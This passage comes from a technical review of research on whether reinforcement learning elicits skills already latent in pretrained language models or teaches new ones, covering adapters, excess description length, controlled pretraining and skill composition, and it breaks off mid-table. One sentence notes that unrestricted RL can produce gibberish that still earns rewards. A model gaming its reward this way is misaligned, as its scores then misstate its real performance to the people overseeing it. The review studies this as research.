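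Pretraining was essential, since guessing around the random weights of an untrained network scored close to zero at every size. Guessing also did not improve GPT-2, a pretrained model with 0.1 billion parameters. Gan and Isola found the same dependence on pretraining in small networks that predicted the next point on a curve. When they pretrained a network on several kinds of curve, some randomly changed copies of it continued a straight line accurately. Without pretraining, small random changes had almost no effect on the network's predictions. If useful changes are this common around large models, they may also help explain why RL with random rewards sometimes works.

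A model can have an ability that random search fails to find. When Gröger and colleagues repeated the procedure with 300 guesses at each noise level, they found experts for GSM8K in 12 of 18 models, but in 10 of the 18 at most 3% of the shortlisted guesses qualified. They found no experts for answering in French in any model, although a shift adapter can make all of the models do it. The vectors that produce French answers occupy a smaller region than those for most of the other abilities they measured, so random changes are less likely to land there.

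### Small changes that store something new

A small change can also store new information. Gröger and colleagues tested this with a cipher that replaces the first letter of the input according to an arbitrary key, and with a lookup table that assigns an arbitrary word to each first letter. They made up both rules, so no model could have learned them in pretraining. Shift adapters got 80% of the cipher answers and 86% of the lookup answers right. With larger tables, a shift adapter could hold about 200 entries before its performance fell. A rank-1 LoRA got 95% of a 500-entry table right.

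The base models could still perform the lookup operation before this training. The researchers averaged 24 shift adapters, each trained on a different table, to get a vector for looking something up in general. With this vector alone, models invented an entry in 98% of their answers. When the researchers added a second vector trained on the contents of a particular table, the models returned its entries. The first vector brought out the existing operation, and the second supplied new facts for it. A shift adapter trained on one table combines the two, so the researchers could not tell from its size alone which part was new.

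Testing on new cases can separate them. When the researchers trained shift adapters on only 8 of the 26 letters in the lookup table, the models correctly answered 28% of prompts that began with those letters and 0.1% of prompts that began with other letters. By contrast, eight examples of a style, such as answering in French or as a pirate, produced 59% of the gain from 80 examples. The test prompts were all new, so storing eight answers cannot explain that gain.

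Success on new cases does not prove that an ability was latent, because a newly learned rule can generalise too. Gröger and colleagues therefore tried to use the untouched model to predict what a shift adapter could learn. They wrote six rules that each assigned one of three answers to a list of invented words, based on features such as the first letter, the number of words or the number of vowels. Before adapting the model, they trained a linear probe to read each answer from its activations.

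The shift adapter learned the rules whose answers the probe could read, and stayed near chance on those where the probe was also near chance. On the vowel rule, where guessing gives 33%, the shift adapter reached 36% to 37% in two of the models, compared with 43% to 48% for a rank-8 LoRA and 52% to 55% for a rank-64 LoRA. A constant vector therefore seems to be a safer test for elicitation than a LoRA, and researchers can use a probe to predict whether the vector is likely to work.

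These shift adapters learned from 10,000 examples per rule. In another experiment, with a much smaller training set and ordinary prompts instead of invented words, a shift adapter could not learn a word-count rule. A model that needs thousands of examples to learn something may be acquiring more than one that needs five, even if their adapters are the same size.

### Excess description length

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much a model takes from its training examples. They use the loss on each answer, which is −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability that the model gives to the correct one. A loss of 1 bit means a probability of 50%, and a loss of 0.1 bits means about 93%. Excess description length (EDL) is

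$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n L_{\text{final}}.$$

Here *ℓ<sub>i</sub>* is the loss on example *i* just before the model trains on it, *n* is the number of examples, and *L*<sub>final</sub> is the trained model's average loss on new examples.

The sum is the number of bits needed to send the answers to someone who has the same questions and an identical copy of the model. The sender compresses each answer using the model's predictions, and both people train their copies on each answer as it arrives. The second term is the number of bits the trained model would need for the same number of new answers. The difference is the information the model has absorbed that also helps on new examples.

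Suppose two models train on the same 1,000 examples, and each model's loss starts at 1 bit per example and ends at 0.1. The first model's loss drops to 0.1 after five examples, so its losses sum to 5 × 1 + 995 × 0.1 = 104.5 bits. Subtracting 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 bits leaves an EDL of 4.5 bits. The second model's loss falls in a straight line over the whole training set, so it averages 0.55 bits, the sum is 550 bits and the EDL is about 450 bits. Measuring loss only before and after training would not distinguish the models. But the first needed about a hundredth as much information, which suggests that training only had to select which of the model's existing abilities to use.

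Donoway and colleagues work through several simple cases that help with reading the measure:

- *Random answers.* If the answers in the training set are random, nothing the model learns from them helps on new examples, and EDL is close to zero. A low EDL is evidence of elicitation only if the model has improved.
- *An ambiguous task.* A reply to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4" or "a simple addition problem". One example may settle which the task requires, and the model then does well on every later question.
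- *Many separate facts.* If a task depends on ten facts and each example shows one at random, it takes 29 examples on average to see them all. EDL per example rises as the model gets close to covering them, which Donoway and colleagues propose as a sign of teaching.
- *A fixed format.* A model that has to write "The answer is" before each answer learns the phrase quickly, and the early drop in loss can hide slower learning of the answers. They recommend counting only the loss on the answer itself.

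EDL also depends on the training settings. A lower learning rate spreads the same drop in loss over more examples and raises EDL, even though the model's initial skill is the same. Batching also raises EDL. If training processes 32 examples before the first update, all 32 count at the initial loss, so the EDL in the example above cannot be less than 32 × 0.9 = 28.8 bits. Comparisons between models therefore need the same training settings.

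*Bits That Count* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, applies the measure to real models of several families and sizes, testing them on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example produced a large fraction of a model's best score. Controlled experiments showed that the difference between elicitation and teaching depends on whether the model already has relevant knowledge.

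Those controlled experiments matter most because they test the measure on cases where researchers know the right answer. Intermediate values are harder to interpret. A model that has all the parts of a skill and only needs to join them may require more information than one that has the whole skill, and less than one that has none of it. A model that learns a simple new rule could also fall in between. Researchers can use EDL to rank these models by how much they had to learn, but can't tell from EDL alone what each one learned.

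### Few examples and large models

The amount of training a model needs also depends on its size. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports fine-tuning three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on written-out solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Just 29 solutions were enough to recover substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter model, while the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models gained little or got worse.

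The researchers also trained a rank-1 LoRA on the large model to check whether it had done better only because it had more parameters to train. This LoRA had 0.03% as many trainable parameters, and performance still improved substantially. They conclude that general reasoning may already be partly latent in larger models. This fits Gan and Isola's finding that random changes to a model's weights are more often useful in larger models.

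However, a larger model may also learn new things from fewer examples, and the rank-1 LoRA does not rule that out. Researchers could check by teaching all three model sizes something they cannot already know, such as an arbitrary cipher. If the large model also learned the cipher from far fewer examples than the smaller ones, its success with 29 solutions would be weaker evidence of latent reasoning.

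The number 29 also understates the amount of training, because a written-out solution contains far more information than a single label. It shows the model how to check a step, when to change approach and how long to continue. The smaller models' loss on held-out solutions fell, so they became better at predicting DeepSeek-R1's text, but they did not become better at solving the problems. Calculating EDL over whole solutions would have counted this improvement as learning, which is another reason to calculate it over only the answers.

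These models had already been post-trained, so the result does not show that pretraining built the reasoning. Some of the gain may also come from memorization, since smaller Qwen2.5 models can recite many older test problems.

### The shortest program that does the task

Numbers of parameters, examples and words of instruction are hard to compare with one another. Vergara-Browne and colleagues convert all of them into the length of a computer program. They define the complexity of a task *T* at score *δ*, for a model with weights *θ*, as

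$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

*P<sub>θ</sub>* is a program that can use the model. It may contain a prompt, the weights of an adapter, or compressed training examples with code that trains the model on them. All of these count towards its length, but standard software libraries do not. Under this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many tasks that would otherwise need a long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available.

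Nobody can calculate the shortest program, so researchers search for short ones, and each one that works sets an upper limit on the complexity. Vergara-Browne and colleagues did this for mathematics, translation and instruction following, using SmolLM3 3B and two sizes of Olmo3. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks. A 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, roughly 90,000 times as much.

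Pretrained checkpoints usually needed much longer programs, from megabytes to gigabytes, to reach their best scores. After post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same scores. A program of several gigabytes can encode a great deal of new skill, so the highest scores are poor evidence that the program only elicited skills the pretrained model already had.

Shorter programs might still exist. On a different mathematics test, Wang and colleagues greatly improved Olmo-3-7B's performance with a two-token opening. That opening is a program of only a few bytes, and picking it out of 20 candidates takes less than five bits. An upper limit in megabytes may therefore reflect the search method more than the model.

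Short programs may work after post-training because it brought out abilities the model already had, or because it stored several megabytes of new ones in the weights, where they no longer count towards the program's length.

A short program is also informative only if the task would be hard without the model. Adding two numbers takes one line of code and no language model at all. Vergara-Browne and colleagues allow for this by defining the information that a model contains about a task as

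$$I(T_\delta;\theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta),$$

where the first term is the length of the shortest program that works without the model. School mathematics problems in ordinary language should score highly on this measure, because a program without a model would have to understand the text. Countdown should score much lower, since a short program can try every combination of the numbers.

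Program length also doesn't reflect running time. A short program could generate millions of practice problems, train a model on them for months and teach it a new skill. To use program length as evidence of elicitation, researchers would have to limit how much computation the program uses.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. The reward-trained vector for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is tiny, but it took an RL run to find. Identifying a RandOpt expert among 5,000 guesses takes about 12 bits, but someone has to test all 5,000 first. Once a group has found and published such a change, anyone with the same model can apply it with almost no effort. Someone judging how easily others could bring out a dangerous ability therefore needs to know both how small the change is and how much work it takes to find.

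## Vary the pretraining data

A small adapter or a short program can show that a base model already had most of an ability, but not how the model came to have it. When the developers have not published the training data, worked solutions in it remain a possible source. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by pretraining models from scratch on data they have chosen:

1. They decide which skills the pretraining data will contain, and how often each will appear.
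2. They pretrain several models on mixtures that differ only in that respect.
3. They give every model the same RL.
4. They compare the trained models with one another and with their base models.

If RL works after pretraining on one mixture and fails after pretraining on another, the difference in the data is the cause. This test gives the most direct evidence of where an ability came from. But researchers who know the data still don't know what a model learned from it, so they have to test each base model before RL.

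### RL settles on one style

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on public mathematical text and up to three sets of worked problems. The solutions in TinyGSM are short, simple programs, those in OpenMathInstruct1 are code in a different style, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are ordinary prose, so the format of an answer shows which set the model is imitating. The researchers then applied RL with school word problems from GSM8K, rewarding only correct final answers.

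A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three sets began to answer almost entirely in the TinyGSM style within its first pass through the problems. Its accuracy rose fastest then, but its pass@64 fell slightly towards the end of training. Yue and colleagues had found a similar trade-off in much larger models. Here, the researchers knew that all three styles came from pretraining and that RL had selected one of them.

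The model could improve without losing the other styles. RL often includes a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. With a stronger penalty, the model kept some of its prose answers, reached about the same accuracy and maintained its pass@64.

RL also does more than select between pretraining datasets. A model pretrained on TinyGSM alone still improved with RL, while its programs became more uniform in layout. When the researchers repeated TinyGSM more often in the pretraining mixture, the models gained more from RL and reached a higher final accuracy.

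Pretraining supplied the answer styles in every case, but RL did not always amplify the most accurate or the most common one. After pretraining with four copies of OpenMathInstruct1, a model used that dataset's style in 62% of its answers and the TinyGSM style in 28%, but RL shifted it to the TinyGSM style. With eight copies, the proportions before RL were similar and the TinyGSM answers were again more accurate, but RL shifted the model to the OpenMathInstruct1 style and overall accuracy fell. Model size also mattered, since the 1-billion-parameter models tended to end up answering in prose.

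### How a rare demonstration becomes the usual answer

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) explains how RL can amplify a method that appears only rarely in pretraining. It uses a task called parity, where the input is a row of numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is their product. A short training example gives only the answer, while a long one gives the running product after each number. For the input 1, −1, −1, 1, the running products are 1, −1, 1, 1.

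Each running product takes one multiplication, so a model learns the long examples quickly. Working out the product of 50 numbers in a single step is far harder, and researchers believe that neural networks would need an impractical number of examples to learn it. Suppose a share *p* of the examples are long. The model learns to write a long, correct answer with probability *p*, and otherwise writes a short guess that is right half the time. Its accuracy when sampled is

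$$p + \frac{1-p}{2} = \frac{1+p}{2},$$

or 62.5% if a quarter of the examples are long.

However, a model that always takes its most likely token may do no better than chance. A long answer begins by copying the first number of the input, and a short guess matches that number half the time, so that number is the most likely first token, with probability (1 + *p*)/2. After it, continuing with a running product has probability 2*p*/(1 + *p*), and stopping has probability (1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*). When *p* is below one-third, stopping is more likely, and the model gives the first number of the input as its whole answer.

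RL changes the balance because long answers are right more often. Suppose that in each round the model trains only on its own correct solutions. These consist of a share *p* of long ones and (1 − *p*)/2 of short ones, so the new share of long answers is

$$p' = \frac{p}{p+(1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

This doubles the odds of a long answer each round. If 1% of the pretraining examples are long, six rounds are enough to raise the share of long answers above one-third, and the long, correct answer becomes the model's most likely one. Tsilivis and colleagues prove a version of this result for a simplified linear model.

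Transformers behaved similarly. When each input had 50 numbers and a quarter of the examples were long, a transformer that always picked the most likely token was still at chance after millions of examples. RL then raised its accuracy to 100% with comparatively few samples. RL could fail if it started too early in pretraining, even though the model's answers became longer.

The same happened with multiplication of five-digit numbers, where 10% or 25% of the pretraining examples included the working. When the model always chose its most likely next token, its accuracy rose from about zero to about 100% after RL. Someone who had tested only the base model's most likely answer would have concluded that RL taught it to multiply, but the model had already learned from the worked examples in pretraining. With seven-digit numbers and working in 10% of the examples, the models never learned the long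 method in pretraining, and RL failed.

This is a very clear case of elicitation, because the researchers put complete solutions into the data. They argue that it is natural to assume the internet contains rare but correct demonstrations of even very hard tasks. That is plausible for school mathematics but less certain for problems at the edge of research. The theory also doesn't explain every result of RL. If each round only multiplied a style's share by its accuracy, the most accurate style would always eventually dominate, but RL moved one of Zhao and colleagues' models to a less accurate style.

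### When RL goes beyond the base model

In the parity task, the pretraining data contained whole solutions of the required length. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested what happens when it contains only shorter ones. They wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems in which some quantities depend on others, and sets them in stories about things such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Problems with more operations are harder. The program has the correct steps for each problem, so it can check every step of an attempt as well as the answer. An attempt counts as correct only if all of them are right, which removes the lucky guesses that complicate pass@k on contest problems.

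The researchers pretrained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then applied RL with 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations.

| Operations in the test problem | Base model with 128 attempts | Change after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | Solves nearly all | Pass@1 rises, but pass@128 does not, whatever problems RL used |
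| 11–14 | Solves some | Pass@128 rises when RL uses 11–14 operations |
| 15–20 | Solves almost none | Pass@128 rises when RL uses 11–14 operations |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL extends a base model's abilities only if pretraining hasn't covered the task so heavily that little is left to gain, and if the RL problems are at the edge of the model's competence, where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds. Gains disappeared when the RL problems were already familiar or far too hard.

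These conditions can explain much of the earlier disagreement about pass@k. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, and found that RL mostly made existing successes more frequent. Studies of synthetic tasks with little pretraining coverage found large gains. This experiment produced both results, at different levels of difficulty. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* found that pass@256 rose when RL used only problems the model had failed eight times, which also fits this explanation. For commercial models, the explanation remains an inference because outsiders cannot measure how well pretraining covered each test.

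The new solutions were longer combinations of familiar operations, so they are evidence for composition. The gain on problems with 15 to 20 operations is the most informative because the base model almost never solved them and the RL practice problems were shorter. But the base model could have failed 128 times and still had a very small chance of success.

A further experiment varied how often models saw the basic steps in a second kind of story during pretraining. Pretraining problems had up to 20 operations in the first kind of story but only two in the second. RL then used both kinds equally, with up to 20 operations in each. When the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, the models failed to carry the longer reasoning over to it after RL. At 1%, they succeeded even on 20-operation problems.

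This is strong evidence that pretraining gave the model enough familiarity with the new setting to apply a known method there, which RL could not easily have done. The pretraining data did not have to include long solutions in that setting. The result does not establish 1% as a general threshold, because 1% of 10 billion tokens is still 100 million tokens of very simple problems.

Next-token prediction can also produce some of the gains that people credit to RL. The researchers added a mid-training stage on problems near the edge of the model's competence, keeping total computation fixed. Mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. A skill that appears after pretraining may therefore come more from the added data than from RL.

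### RL at different points in pretraining

Stopping pretraining early also varies what a model has learned. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 50 billion tokens of text, about a fifth of it mathematics. At successive checkpoints, the researchers applied RL directly, fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, or fine-tuned it and then applied RL.

RL raised GSM8K accuracy from about 2% to about 18% on a checkpoint pretrained on only 4 billion tokens. By 10 billion tokens, RL alone matched SFT followed by RL on pass@1, even though it used only final answers, not worked solutions. Between those two points, however, whether a run improved depended on the random seed, and the reported scores exclude the runs that failed.

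The content of pretraining seems to matter more than the number of tokens. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, an early checkpoint of OLMo-2-7B gained almost nothing from correct rewards, and Gröger and colleagues' shift adapters brought out little from that model until it had seen far more than 4 billion tokens. *RL Excursions* gives more direct evidence from the harder MATH problems, on which RL initially did less well. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to pretraining substantially increased the gain from RL. In a separate test, enlarging the model to 4 billion parameters raised accuracy both before and after RL but did not increase the gain.

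Base-model checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k afterwards, so the researchers suggest it as a low-compute check before a compute-intensive run. But pass@k before RL is better evidence of a model's final score than of how much it will improve, because a model that starts with a high score can finish with one even if training adds little, as the 4-billion-parameter model showed.

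Direct RL raised pass@32, while RL after SFT slightly lowered it. The researchers suspect that the model had already seen solutions to the same questions during SFT, so RL refined those solutions, whereas in direct RL the model had to find new ones. This explanation fits the requirement that pretraining leave room for improvement.

SFT alone beat direct RL on pass@32 when it had enough variety, with all of the available solutions (about 23 per question) in its training data. Among the methods that used one solution per question, averaging the RL and SFT updates at each step gave the best pass@32 but lowered pass@1 somewhat. Direct RL also left scores on six non-mathematical benchmarks almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them by 4 to 8 points on average. A fall in pass@k after a full training pipeline is therefore not good evidence that RL itself always narrows what a model can do.

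### Whether pretraining also limits later exploration

The experiments so far treat pretraining as a source of useful methods. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that it also keeps a model close to the ways of reasoning found in human text. Most text records conclusions without the steps that led to them, so a model can learn superficial patterns instead of a general method. RL then starts from those patterns and may never reach a better strategy. They propose using rewards from the start to teach models to reason, beginning with synthetic tasks that have a small vocabulary.

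Their main evidence comes from Go on a reduced 9 × 9 board. One agent learned by RL from scratch. Another first imitated games by the top 100 players, then trained by RL with a KL penalty. The agent trained from scratch won every game against a version that had only imitated people. It won 66% of games against the agent trained with both imitation and RL when the penalty strength was 0.1, and 92% when it was 0.5.

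The result shows that staying close to human play can limit an agent. But the change from 66% to 92% came from the penalty, not from pretraining. Han and colleagues accept that both agents could reach the same strategy without the penalty and with unlimited training. They consider this impractical for language models because unrestricted RL can lead to gibberish that still earns rewards. Yet Zhao and colleagues removed the penalty in their small models and got similar performance. ProRL loosened the penalty by periodically updating the reference copy of the model.

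Han and colleagues also asked models to solve simple tasks in two obscure programming languages, with the rules and examples in the prompt. Average accuracy was 12% in one and 29% in the other. OpenAI's o1, which had been through extensive RL, did best overall, but in the harder language it sorted five elements correctly only 1% of the time. These results show that the models of that period transferred familiar algorithms poorly, but we can't tell whether pretraining prevented better transfer, because there was no comparable language model trained by RL from scratch.

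The parity results support part of Han and colleagues' argument, since the transformers learned almost nothing about how to calculate parity from millions of answers without working. But a minority of long demonstrations was enough for RL to build on, so incomplete text need not hold a model back if some of the text shows the method. The systems that proved long-open mathematical problems had learned from human text and still produced a new construction, which also makes a strict limit from pretraining unlikely. Pretraining may still make some strategies slower to find.

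### Lower pretraining loss and later ability

The controlled models have between 100 million and 4 billion parameters, and most of their data is mathematics that the researchers selected or generated. The synthetic tasks use few basic operations and a program can check every answer, whereas ordinary text contains many overlapping skills, incomplete explanations and mistakes. Even going from 150 million to 1 billion parameters changed which style RL amplified. The exact thresholds therefore probably won't carry over to frontier models, but the evidence that changing the pretraining data can change what RL achieves does.

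Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a frontier model, but its developers can measure how well it predicts text before post-training. The usual measure is the average loss per token, calculated with natural logarithms and also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, notes that this loss measures prediction, not task success, but tracks perceived real-world performance well.

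In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) published this measure for the company's base models. Pachocki argues that training a good predictor creates most of a model's intelligence and that other techniques mostly harness it. This view is close to the latent-skills claim. In response, Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and wrote that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

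OpenAI's figures cover 13 models, tested on internal code that the company had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then. The geometric mean probability given to the correct token grew by about 2% a year in the earlier period and 17% a year in the later one.

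The earlier period doesn't fit a simple link between loss and ability. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The measurements may hide some improvement in loss, because the test set was small and OpenAI changed its tokenizer, but the error would have to be large to account for so much progress.

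In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and found that base-model loss and release date together predicted their scores on a general capabilities index well. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3-point yearly rise at the open-weight frontier. The result was much the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or other material.

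Progress that loss does not explain could come from post-training that teaches new skills or gets more out of existing ones. It could also come from differences between base models that barely affect their average loss. For example, a kind of problem that makes up 1% of the text has only a small effect on the average. Yet in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, RL could extend the model's reasoning to a new kind of story when such stories made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when they made up 0.1%.

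## Test whether known skills combine into new ones

A model can perform each step of a solution separately and still fail to produce the whole solution. It also has to identify that a problem requires several skills, select the right ones and apply them in the right order. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) found that even with examples in the prompt, success depended on recognising that a task combined several skills and matching each skill to its step.

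To test whether known skills combine into new ones, researchers make sure a model has the individual skills but has not been taught to combine them, then apply RL. In most of these experiments, they teach these skills by fine-tuning so that they know exactly which ones the model had before RL. The results are therefore evidence about whether RL can combine skills, but only indirect evidence about whether pretraining supplied them.

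### How often RL meets a success

Suppose a solution takes five steps and the model performs each one correctly 95% of the time. If it always used the right skills in the right order, it would succeed in 0.95⁵, or 77%, of its attempts. But suppose it has four skills to choose from at each step and chooses at random. Its success rate is then

$$\frac{0.95^5}{4^5} \approx 0.08\%.$$

GRPO trains a model on differences in reward within a group of answers to the same problem, so a group in which every answer fails provides no training signal. With a success rate of 0.08%, a group of 16 answers contains a success about 1% of the time, so 2,000 practice problems produce about 24 useful groups. If the model tries the right order 5% of the time, 47% of groups contain a success, and the same problems produce about 940 useful groups.

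The model is equally good at the individual steps in both cases. Making it perfect at them would raise the success rate of random ordering only from 0.08% to 0.1%. Shortening the problems helps far more. With two steps, even random choices produce a success in about 60% of groups, so a model could learn to combine skills on short problems and then move on to longer ones, provided the habit carries over.

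### Nested functions on strings

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, found that it can carry over. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of text and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One removes repeated letters, turning "tihess" into "tihes", and another deletes vowels, turning "tihes" into "ths". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct worked out the results with the definitions in its prompts. The researchers kept its correct solutions, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples, so that it learned to apply each function from its name alone.

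They then divided the functions into two sets, ran RL on one and tested the model on combinations of the other. RL on single functions raised accuracy on single functions to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on nested pairs and near zero on longer combinations. RL on pairs raised accuracy on pairs to 64%. It also raised accuracy from about 5% to 30% on three nested functions and from 1% to 15% on four, although the training included neither.

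The type of training mattered too. When the researchers repeatedly fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions to the same pairs, accuracy reached only 15% on pairs and never exceeded 2.6% on combinations of three functions. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar contrast on another task, where fine-tuning on successes produced many shortcuts, often invalid, while RL led the model to favor valid procedures it could reuse.

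The model's mistakes also changed. Before RL on pairs, more than half of its answers to problems with three functions ignored the nesting, for example by working out only one function, and more than a third misread it. After RL on pairs, no answer ignored the nesting, and the most common failure was a mistake within a single function.

Yuan and colleagues presented these results at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, as evidence that RL can teach new skills by composing old ones. Repeated sampling supports this conclusion: on five nested functions, the RL model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024, whereas in most of the comparisons by Yue and colleagues the lead disappeared.

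However, the model could already solve most of the pairs before RL, given enough attempts. RL therefore had successes to reward from the start, and only the extension to longer nestings was new. The prompts were also written as Python code, so the model had probably seen many similar nested function calls in pretraining. It may have known what f(g(x)) means and needed only to apply that knowledge to functions whose definitions it could not see.

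The skill also transferred to Countdown, a number game. The researchers taught a model the basics of both the string task and Countdown, then ran RL on string problems only. Its accuracy on three-number Countdown puzzles rose from about 17% to 35%, compared with 20% after RL on single functions. A model that had not learned the basics of Countdown failed completely. RL on strings seems to have taught something general, though it may only have been a habit of completing every step.

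### Joining memory with the prompt

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, tested whether a model can combine facts it remembers from training with facts given in the prompt. They invented thousands of people, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to remember some facts about them, and gave other facts only in the prompt. A question that needs both might ask for the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's chief editor. The prompt names the editor, and the model has to remember who the partner is and what the partner does.

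The researchers fine-tuned the model on questions that needed either memory alone or the prompt alone, then ran RL on mixed questions that needed both. Before RL, the model answered between 24% and 35% of the mixed questions correctly, depending on how unfamiliar the chain of relations was. RL on 12,800 mixed questions nearly doubled these scores. Models that had learned only one of the two skills did not generalise well.

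Other models were fine-tuned on a small number of mixed questions without being taught the separate skills. This gave them similar starting scores, but they gained almost nothing from RL, so the starting score did not predict the gain. Fine-tuning on all the mixed questions did not replace the separate skills either, giving 90% accuracy on familiar chains but only 18% on chains that included a new relation.

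Cheng and colleagues conclude that RL creates new combinations only when the model has the separate skills, and otherwise amplifies what the model can already do. In support of this, the model with both skills kept its lead over its starting version even with 512 attempts. But the starting version already combined the skills in a quarter or more of its answers. The training questions for each separate skill also chained two to five facts, so the model had plenty of practice at chaining and mainly had to learn to switch sources. As few as 50 mixed examples improved it significantly with either RL or fine-tuning, so it lacked little by the standards of the adapter experiments.

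### When RL did not learn to combine

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) reports a different result with arithmetic in a finite field. The field has 11 numbers, 0 to 10, and results wrap around, so 7 + 5 is 1. Every problem replaces the numbers with arbitrary symbols. In some problems, the model must find the result of several operations on a starting number, while in others it must find the starting number from the result.

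The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on these problems, then ran RL on chains of three to five problems in which each answer feeds into the next. The model did not improve, although it could solve the problems individually. When the fine-tuning data also included chains of two, RL greatly improved performance on the longer chains.

In the same study, RL was very good at choosing between known methods. A model can solve either type of problem by working forwards from the start or backwards from the result, but forwards is easier when the start is known and backwards when it isn't. The researchers fine-tuned models on one or both methods using problems with two to five steps, and tested them on problems with six to nine:

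| Methods in the fine-tuning data | Accuracy before RL | After RL on 2–5 steps | After RL on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both, assigned at random | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The model that knew both methods learned to use the easier one for each problem, mostly within about 40 RL steps. It learned a new rule for choosing between methods it already knew, as the selection claim predicts, and RL never produced a third method. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, RL moved nearly all answers to a single style.

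*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) reports a second negative result. Models with up to 32 billion parameters received coloured grids before and after a change and had to write a program that makes the same change, in a language with 119 basic operations. RL after fine-tuning on one-operation programs produced no solutions to tasks that needed two operations.

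Training examples with two operations helped only if they needed both. Flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, which is a single operation in this language, so a model can learn that example without combining anything. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on examples with such shortcuts solved 0.6% of the two-operation tasks with 64 attempts per task. When trained on examples without shortcuts, it solved 18.3%. RL then raised the solve rate by about two percentage points with 64 attempts, but didn't raise it with 256 or more, and didn't enable the model to write longer programs.

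### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in many ways, but the most likely explanation for their different results is how often the model succeeded before RL. Yuan and colleagues ran RL on pairs, the shortest possible combinations, which their model could already solve some of the time. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of at least three. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with pretraining data support this explanation, since RL worked only on problems at the edge of the model's competence.

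The tasks also differ in how much the model has to search. A prompt with func_2(func_16(x)) gives the functions and their order, so the model only has to apply them. In Ma and Anand's task, the model has to find a pair of operations that works among 14,161 ordered pairs, many of which don't fit together. RL can make a model better at carrying out a given combination without making it better at finding one.

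Fine-tuning may also have contributed. Llama learned the string functions from two passes over a large set of solutions that it had generated itself. The finite-field model was trained for 20 passes on 2,048 solutions in a fixed layout. Each solution ended after one answer, so the model may have learned to stop there.

The RL settings let Llama explore more than the finite-field model. Llama wrote 16 answers per problem at a temperature of 1.0, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The finite-field model, which was much smaller, wrote eight at 0.7, with a penalty. But doubling the number of answers can at most double the share of useful groups, and doing so brought no clear gain in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiments on single problems. A better test would keep their setup and start RL with chains of two.

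### Two measurements before RL

Qu proposes to predict the effect of RL from two measurements of the starting model. The first is how often it writes a complete correct solution, measured by pass@*k* with as many attempts as the researchers can afford, and with a check of some solutions for lucky answers. The second is whether it can perform each step alone, when the prompt supplies the intermediate state and names the operation. Because one missing step can block a solution, the score for a problem *x* is that of the weakest step:

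$$c(x) = \min_j q_j(x),$$

where *q<sub>j</sub>* is the probability of performing step *j* correctly. The two measurements give four cases:

| Complete solutions appear | Each step works alone | Prediction | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
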